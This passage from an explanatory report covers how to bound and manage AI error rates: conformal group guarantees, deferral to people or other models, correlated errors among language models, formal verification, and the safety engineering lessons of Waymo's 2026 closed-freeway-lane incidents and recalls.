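Going from 720 groups to 3.7 million multiplies the number of cases needed by only 2.3, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on the formula, and it may overstate the number needed, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum that applies even when there are few groups. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), halving the error takes at least about eight times as many cases for the simplest predictions and more for complex ones. Halving the uncertainty about a single error rate takes only four times as many.

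### A test on language models

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested group guarantees on three small models that answered the ARC-Challenge science questions and could abstain. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers, with 95% confidence. Each of the 500 trials used a random half of the 1,172 questions to set the threshold for abstaining and the other half to test it.

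A single threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes. In one experiment, the threshold was set on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

The hard questions in this test were those on which the model itself had low confidence, so the test's design was partly responsible for the failure of a single confidence threshold. But when Salem and colleagues used a different model's confidence to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions failed in 2% of trials for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma.

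Their full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. It sets a threshold for each group using the same type of limit as Geifman and El-Yaniv, and divides the 5% chance of failure among the groups so that all the limits hold at once. The system first tries the threshold of a question's most specific group. If the question doesn't pass, it tries the broader groups in turn, and it abstains if none of them accepts the question. These are the results when the mix of questions stayed the same:

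| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, hierarchy | Trials over 10%, one threshold | Trials over 10%, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 9% | 3% |

The single threshold failed more often than the permitted 5% even when the mix did not change. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that their method searches 100 possible thresholds without allowing for the greater chance that one of them passes by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does allow for this.

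By the rule of three, no failures in 500 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the trials reshuffle the same 1,172 questions and so aren't independent.

The hierarchy's success came mostly from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it answered only as many questions as the hierarchy, it protected the difficulty groups about equally well. For Qwen and Llama, the worst-affected group went over 10% in only 1% to 2% of trials with either method. At the single threshold's usual coverage, this happened in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. A single threshold can therefore protect these groups if it is strict enough, but a manager who watches only the average cannot tell how strict it needs to be. The hierarchy determines this from the calibration data.

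On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and the method declined to answer any. Llama answered some questions, but the error rate in its worst group was still 1.4 percentage points over the limit. Many of the subject and difficulty groups had too few calibration cases. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a group needs at least 29 answered cases without a mistake. If the 5% chance of a wrong certification is split evenly across five groups, each needs 44, and if it is split across 720 groups, each needs 91. Protecting many groups therefore adds fairly few cases to what each group needs, but each group must still have them.

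### When the cases change

All these bounds assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Three hundred clean tests in June support no limit for December's mail.

A marginal guarantee can fail when the mix of groups changes. If the group with 54% coverage grows from a tenth of all cases to half, overall coverage falls from 90% to 74%. Separate 90% guarantees for each group still hold, because any mixture of groups with 90% coverage also has 90% coverage. They fail only when the cases within a group change or a new kind of case arrives.

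An operator can cause such a change without noticing. When Salem and colleagues kept Qwen's threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate among its answers rose from 7% to 20%. Resetting the threshold for the new prompt brought the error rate back to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, finds that semantic entropy, stated confidence and most other confidence scores for language models have no guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or subject changes, and that conformal methods for generated text still work only in narrow settings.

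If staff know how the mix has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its developers calibrated it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but 95% of patients are adults when it is in use. Each adult scan should then count 1.9 times (95 ÷ 50) and each infant scan 0.1 times (5 ÷ 50). By the usual formula, 1,000 scans weighted this way give about as much information as 550 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that the relationship between scans and diseases hasn't changed. Reweighting can't help with kinds of patients missing from the calibration data.

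If the cases drift gradually, staff can keep updating the cutoff as new right answers come in, for example by using only the latest cases or by counting each case 1% less than the one after it. The guarantee then weakens by up to twice the weighted average distance between the old cases and the new one, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If every old case is at a distance of 0.05, a 90% guarantee drops to 80%. Nobody knows these distances in practice, so staff have to judge how quickly to phase out old cases. Phasing them out faster also leaves less data. With a 1% discount per case, the calibration set is never worth more than about 200 equally weighted cases, and coverage can easily be four points off target by chance.

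Updating also requires someone to learn the right answers soon enough. A post office finds out about many misread addresses within days, when the letters come back, but a hospital may wait years to find out whether a patient whose scan looked clear had a tumour.

Conformal methods can also flag unfamiliar cases, but the guarantee covers only false alarms. Staff can ensure that the detector flags no more than 5% of ordinary envelopes. The share of unfamiliar envelopes it catches depends on the score it uses, and no bound applies to those it misses.

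### What an overall bound implies for a hidden group

A bound on the overall error rate can also limit the error rate in a weak area, even one that nobody has identified. If the overall error rate is at most r, then a group that makes up a share s of the cases has an error rate of at most r/s, since it can't contain more errors than there are in total. System B's overall error rate is 10% and its weak area makes up 20% of the cases, so the limit for that area is 50%, which is its actual error rate.

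Suppose the post office wants an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 1% of the mail, including groups nobody has thought of. The overall error rate then has to be at most 0.05%, which takes 6,000 tests without an error to show. If the post office is only worried about one group, such as Portuguese addresses, 60 tests without an error on those addresses are enough. If they make up 1% of the mail, finding 60 of them in a random sample would also take about 6,000 letters, so the amount of testing needn't differ much. But the machine has to be much more accurate to protect every hidden group, misreading at most one letter in 2,000 overall instead of one Portuguese address in 20.

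Few of the systems described so far come close to the stricter standard without declining most of their work. Bounds are therefore a practical safeguard mainly for groups that have enough cases and that either someone has named or a rule based on recorded attributes can identify. They protect hidden groups much less, and may not protect very small ones at all. For example, Bhatia's puzzle program failed on two of 3,000 random boards, which supports an upper limit of about 0.2% on its overall error rate. Boards within 20 moves of the solution make up about one in three million, so the program could fail on all of them without exceeding that limit.

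## Who or what takes over the cases a system cannot handle?

When a system declines a case, someone or something else has to handle it. This fallback reduces errors only if it does better than the system on the cases it receives. It also has to be available in time, and it shouldn't tend to make the same mistakes as the system.

A fallback's average error rate can be misleading. In an earlier example, a person who errs 5% of the time took over system B's 200 weak cases and cut the total from 100 errors to 10. But if the 5% comes from ordinary cases and the person gets 40% of these harder ones wrong, the total falls only to 80. If the person gets half of them wrong, the total stays at 100.

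A fallback can just as easily be unavailable when it is needed. Suppose a machine processes 10,000 envelopes a day and passes the ones it rejects to a clerk who can read 600. If it rejects 5%, the clerk finishes all 500. If the rejection rate doubles in December, 400 envelopes are left over each day. Other fallbacks have far less time to respond, such as a driver who must take over from a self-driving car within seconds.

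### Handing over to whoever is more likely to be right

The thresholds described earlier depend on the system's confidence and treat the fallback as equally good at everything. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which also accounts for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who takes over. Its hypothetical example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a type without pigment. An ordinary threshold would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low.

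Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is when all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free. The system should hand over a case when

chance that the system's best answer is right ≤ chance that the person is right

with both chances estimated for that particular kind of case. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every case.

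Suppose the post office has 100 envelopes with smudged postcodes and 100 with foreign addresses:

| Envelopes | Machine is right | Clerk is right |
|---|---|---|
| Smudged postcodes | 60% | 50% |
| Foreign addresses | 85% | 97% |

The machine's confidence is lowest on the smudged postcodes. If it passes those to the clerk and reads the foreign addresses itself, the expected total is 50 + 15 = 65 errors, more than the 55 the machine would make alone. If it passes the foreign addresses to the clerk instead, the expected total is 40 + 3 = 43 errors, fewer than the machine's 55 or the clerk's 53 when working alone.

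To train a system to do this, Mozannar and Sontag add one extra output, "hand over", to the usual outputs for each possible label. The training then minimises

−log(output for the right label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "hand over")

The second term raises the "hand over" output on the kinds of cases the person usually gets right. After perfect training, each output equals the chance that its choice leads to a right answer, divided by 1 plus the person's chance of being right. For a foreign address, the best label gets 0.85 ÷ 1.97 = 0.43 and "hand over" gets 0.97 ÷ 1.97 = 0.49, so the clerk reads it. For a smudged postcode, the best label gets 0.40 and "hand over" gets 0.33, so the machine reads it.

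Training the two decisions together also lets a small model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can draw only one straight line through data from two groups of cases. It does badly on both groups if it tries to fit both, but if a person already handles one group perfectly, the model can use its line for the other.

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants and of patients. In one experiment, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but judged one group erratically and was less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still beat either alone, because the model mostly handed over cases from the group that the decision-maker judged well. However, each decision-maker was simulated by a second neural network, with 30% of its decisions on one group reversed at random.

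When the experts are real people, the method needs records of their past decisions, and those records go out of date when staff leave or improve. Researchers have since extended the method to choose among several experts, as in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), and to handle experts who change over time, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### A success in breast screening

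The best evidence that splitting work between AI and people can succeed comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. According to Lund University, the trial used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The measured cut in workload was 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, José Daniel Sánchez's (2026) review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses.

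The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final analysis in The Lancet in January. These are the main results, with the detection rates from Sánchez's review:

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
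|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers missed at screening that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They matter most here because a triage system that sent the wrong mammograms to a single reader would cause more of them. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

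Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

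In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own. Only the women with the highest AI risk scores got a second reading. The trial can't separate the effect of this triage from the effect of the AI's marks on the images.

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used a different type of imaging as its fallback. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). In the trial, software analysed mammograms that radiologists had judged normal and picked out 1,315 women at high risk. Some of them then had an MRI scan and the others did not. Over 27 months, the rate of late detection (interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes) was 4.8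 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly 3 women against 17, and with so few cases the exact ratio is uncertain. Sending the same mammograms to a third radiologist might have achieved much less, because some tumours hardly show on a mammogram.

### When people see the machine's answer

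In many workplaces nobody splits the cases between the AI and people. The AI answers everything, and a person decides whether to accept each answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

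AI can still help people despite that result, because a person working with AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the losses were mainly in decision tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising. Human-AI combinations also did better where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

A person who can't tell which of an AI's answers are wrong can lower its accuracy by overruling it. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a person overrules 10 of its answers at random. On average, this makes nine right answers wrong and corrects one wrong answer, so the score drops to 82. Someone who knows the subject better than the AI has a better chance of overruling the wrong answers.

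The same thing may have happened with GPT-4 in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% on written cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that researchers should study how people learn to work with AI, including from feedback. It also points to ample evidence that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments can outperform either alone. The person has to answer before seeing the AI's answer for the judgments to be independent. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, which is presumably why few workplaces do it.

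### Attention, skill and hard cases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The consultants who followed GPT-4 and chose the wrong brand may have shown this bias. In the medical studies Sánchez reviews, readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors trained in how AI works still followed its wrong advice. Sánchez rates this evidence as weaker than the trials showing benefits because it comes from single or limited studies.

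The more reliable a system is, the harder it is for the person checking it to stay alert. If a machine misreads one envelope in 1,000, a clerk checking its work could approve everything without looking and still be right about 99.9% of the time. A supervisor counting the clerk's mistakes would have to check thousands of envelopes to notice.

When a system hands over only the rare difficult cases, people don't have to review the ones it gets right, but they also lose practice. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. In a separate randomised trial, using AI raised doctors' detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors may therefore do better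 with AI than they ever did alone, but worse than before if it stops working.

The cases a system hands over may also be hard for everyone, like the smudged postcodes that nobody can read reliably. A good fallback for these cases has more information, as the MRI scans did, or can ask for it. For example, a clerk who can phone the sender is more useful than one with excellent eyesight.

### Passing the case to another machine

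The fallback can also be another AI model. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the cases it is unsure about to a larger one. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per question and the large one 20 cents. If the small model passes on 30% of questions, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 cents instead of 20. The saving depends only on how many questions the small model passes on, but the number of errors also depends on whether those are the ones it would have got wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that if the confidence score ranks answers no better than chance, a cascade does no better than passing on questions at random.

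A simple tool is enough for some weak areas. A language model that is bad at long multiplication can use a calculator, and one that has not learned someone's birthday can look it up, provided it detects that it needs to.

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. Chen tested four routers that could send each question to any of 15 models. With the best router, 90.6% of the answers were right, compared with 90.1% when every question went to the best single model. That difference is too small to mean anything. Another router, a language model given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Chen's explanation is that it is hard to tell from a question which leading model will be right when they disagree.

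No router, vote or cascade can give a right answer that none of its models gave, so the share of questions that all of them get wrong limits what any combination can achieve. *CO · FAILURE* (Chen, 2026), a correction from September, found no problem that all 67 models failed in a test of 330 mathematics problems. Chen had reported in June 2026 that all the models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, but an audit traced all these failures to the evaluation. In 16 cases the grading was faulty, for example because no reply could match the reference answer, and in the other an answer had been cut off. In principle, then, combining models could remove nearly all the errors on such tests, if someone knew which model to trust each time.

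### Two systems that fail together

A common safeguard is to have two systems answer and accept the answer only if they agree. Suppose two machines each misread 10% of envelopes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of envelopes. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 10%, and the second machine catches none of the first one's errors.

Most pairs lie somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both get wrong:

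p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With both error rates at 10%, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × ρ. The last column assumes that the machines give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Machines disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% |
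| 0.26 | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

A clerk settles the cases where two machines disagree, so the pair that disagrees least gives the clerk the least work but also lets the most errors through. If two machines agree on everything, their manager can't tell from that whether both are excellent or both have the same weak areas.

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across pairs of language models, using probes of the models' internal states to judge whether claims were true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 when both models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different ones, but mixing families made little practical difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with another kind of probe the mixed pairs accepted more. Improving the models'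 accuracy helps more. If each machine's error rate fell from 10% to 5% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both would be wrong on only 2.0% of envelopes.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses pairs of models that consistently get the comparison backwards.

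### How alike are language models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so their mistakes may overlap more as models improve.

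This similarity also distorts evaluation. When one model marks another's answers, it tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Majority voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

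Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on Kohli's three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

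These measurements depend on the answer key. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, on questions people often disagreed about. Chen's audit also showed how a faulty key can make models appear to share a weak area when they don't. Still, the similarity appears in several tests with different keys, and it is much too large for anyone to assume that a second model's errors are independent.

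### Answers that a machine can check

A system's confidence matters less if someone can check the answer itself. The post office can look up every address its machine reads in a list of real addresses. If the machine reads a street name that doesn't exist in that postcode, it has misread something, however confident it was. The list contains information that the machine didn't use, so the two are unlikely to fail together. The check misses a misreading that produces another real address.

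Software allows a much stronger check, called formal verification. A developer states precisely what a program must do or never do, then writes a mathematical proof that it complies on every input the statement covers. A separate program, the proof checker, examines each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is an ideal use of language models, because if a model hallucinates nonsense, the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again.

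A failed proof works like an abstention. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* describes a test from late 2025 in which language models had to write programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. They succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three systems for writing such proofs. Even the 27% rate is useful, but only because a checker can tell the good programs from the bad ones. The result is 27% coverage with almost no false proofs, and no one has to rely on the model's stated confidence.

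The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labour it required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its machine-checked proof from 2005 is about 60,000 lines of code. Language models can now do some of this work. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* reports that their success rate on tests that asked only for verification in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% within a year. Kleppmann argues that if verification becomes much cheaper, developers could verify far more software.

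A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that the program computes the right results. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* makes the same point. It describes how engineers verified parts of a blockchain and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The stated property has to rule out everything that would count as a bug. Nobody knows how to write such a property for a diagnosis or a piece of business advice, and it is easy to get wrong even for simple programs. For example, if the stated property is only that a sorting program returns a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

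## Which engineering practices keep the safeguards working in use?

A threshold or fallback that worked in testing can stop working later because the cases, the software or the staff change. Safety engineers plan for this. They assume that every machine performs badly in some conditions, so they specify the conditions in which it may run, keep it within them and check that it stayed within them. A lift, for example, has a plate stating its maximum load and a sensor that keeps it from moving when it is overloaded. Among AI systems, self-driving cars have some of the most developed practices of this kind.

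### Where a system may run

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers intend it to run in. For a self-driving car, these can include places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A post office manager who lets the address machine read only printed labels has also set a domain. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that require manufacturers to state their cars' domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

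Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A self-driving car can use its map to stay out of a city where it may not drive, and its operator can use a weather forecast to keep it off the road in a storm. But to stay out of unannounced roadworks, the car has to recognise the cones and signs. If it misses them, it will leave its permitted domain without detecting this.

A car that detects a problem it can't handle should perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means stopping where a crash is least likely, such as on the hard shoulder. This is a form of abstention, but it is harder than a chatbot's because a car that stops in the middle lane of a freeway creates a new danger.

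A system can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. That day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its fleet could drive, excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction works even if a car fails to recognise water, though it can also keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

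### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a car's camera and software may work as intended, but the car may still misread a scene of a kind the system handles poorly. The standard treats such weak areas as a normal engineering problem. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor.

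ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have checked that the car copes | Engineers know that the car may behave dangerously |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car may behave dangerously, and nobody knows it |

Engineers aim to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards through simulation, test drives and incident reports. Once they know about a hazard, they can repair the software or exclude the scenario from the car's operating domain.

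Although nobody can count the unknown hazards, the birdwatcher's method described earlier can estimate the chance that the next surprise on a test drive will be of a new kind. It can't estimate how dangerous that surprise will be.

### Making the case for safety

Before putting a system into use, its developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should cover, but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark.

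The writer splits a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on freeways", into narrower ones that evidence can support. One part might look like this:

- Claim: the car stays out of closed lanes.
- Argument: it recognises cones, signs and barriers, and it receives a list of planned closures every evening.
- Evidence: results from simulated and staged closures, listed separately for each type of layout.
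- Assumption: road crews set out real closures much like the ones in the tests.

Once the assumption is written down, someone can check it. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims still hold in use. For this claim, the indicator could be how often cars enter closed lanes per million freeway miles. If it rises above a set limit, the developer has to revise the argument or the car, even if nobody has been hurt.

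A developer could still write a persuasive case by choosing favourable evidence. The standard therefore also calls for an independent assessment.

### What to watch while the system runs

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it works and switching to a fallback when something looks wrong. A robotaxi company might watch signals like these:

| Signal | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
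| Quality of the input | Mud covers a camera | The car slows down or stops |
| Confidence | The software is unsure whether a lane is open | The car asks a remote assistant |
| Disagreement | The map shows an open lane, but the camera detects cones | The car treats the lane as closed |
| Surroundings | The weather service issues a flood warning | The company keeps cars out of the area |
| Outcomes | Several cars enter closed lanes | The company restricts the whole fleet |

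Confidence alone is a weak signal because systems can be wrong with high confidence. Disagreement between two separate sources of information can reveal some of those errors. Checking outcomes can reveal more of them, but only after the first error has happened.

Engineers should then turn each incident into a test. They reconstruct it in simulation and vary it, for example by moving the cones, changing the light or adding a truck that blocks the view. Without the variations, a repair may work only for the closure that prompted it. They add the new tests to the set that every later version has to pass.

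Even a repair that passes its tests may not work on the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus stopped signalling, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations. The district counted at least five after Waymo had assured it that a software fix was in place.

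### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's average safety record is good. According to company figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

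The same cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the dates up to June, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn counts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. |
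| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. |
| 9 November | Three more incidents followed. |
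| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down (Potter describes the video in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's freeway ban applied only within the state, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. It continued its city service, with more than half a million rides a week.

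None of the autumn closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a count of injury crashes would not have included them. They were still dangerous, because a closed lane may have people working in it. Counting entries into closed lanes would have shown the problem in April.

The average also combines different kinds of driving. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025 and paused them in May, so the public freeway service had run for only about six months when the mileage count ended in June. Results vary between cities too. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

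The useful figure is the share of freeway lane closures that the cars mishandle, just as the useful figure for Bhatia's puzzle program was its error rate on nearly solved boards. Dividing the incidents by all rides would make them look negligible, because most rides probably never come near a closed freeway lane. Eleven incidents in about six weeks is fewer than one per 250,000 rides, if the number of rides was steady.

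Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at MIT, also warned Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists.

Detection inside the car failed first. NHTSA's report gives two possible causes for the May incidents: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either way, the car didn't stop or stay out of the zone. Remote staff can help a car in difficulty, but they may not find out in time if the car doesn't alert them.

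The June repair then proved inadequate. Waymo had intended it to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more priority and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and its remote assistance. In the terms of ISO 21448, the hazard had been known since April, and Waymo reopened the freeways as if the repair had resolved it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's DMV restricted the permit because cars kept entering construction zones despite those corrective actions.

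Waymo also responded more slowly in the autumn than in May, when it restricted freeway driving within a day. In the autumn, it had eight incidents by 6 November and three more on 9 November, and it paused nationwide only after California's order. A limit agreed in advance, such as two closed-lane entries after the repair, would probably have ended the freeway service sooner.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three each on 5 and 9 November. The cars share much of their software, so if one misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it too, much as similar language models tend to make the same mistakes. One weakness can therefore cause several dangerous incidents across a fleet in a day.

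Restricting the domain worked immediately, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The restriction is also easy to enforce, since the map shows which roads are freeways. Waymo owns every car, so it can change the whole fleet without waiting for customers to install anything.

Outside oversight also worked, though late. Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), and Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. That problem still had no fix at the end of November, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways. Before they can return to freeways in California, Waymo has to show that they can reliably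 detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

California has also added a safeguard that doesn't rely on the car's judgment. In an emergency, officials can issue a notice closing an area to self-driving vehicles, and any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This helps only if officials issue the notice and the company acts on it quickly.

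### Systems that accept any question

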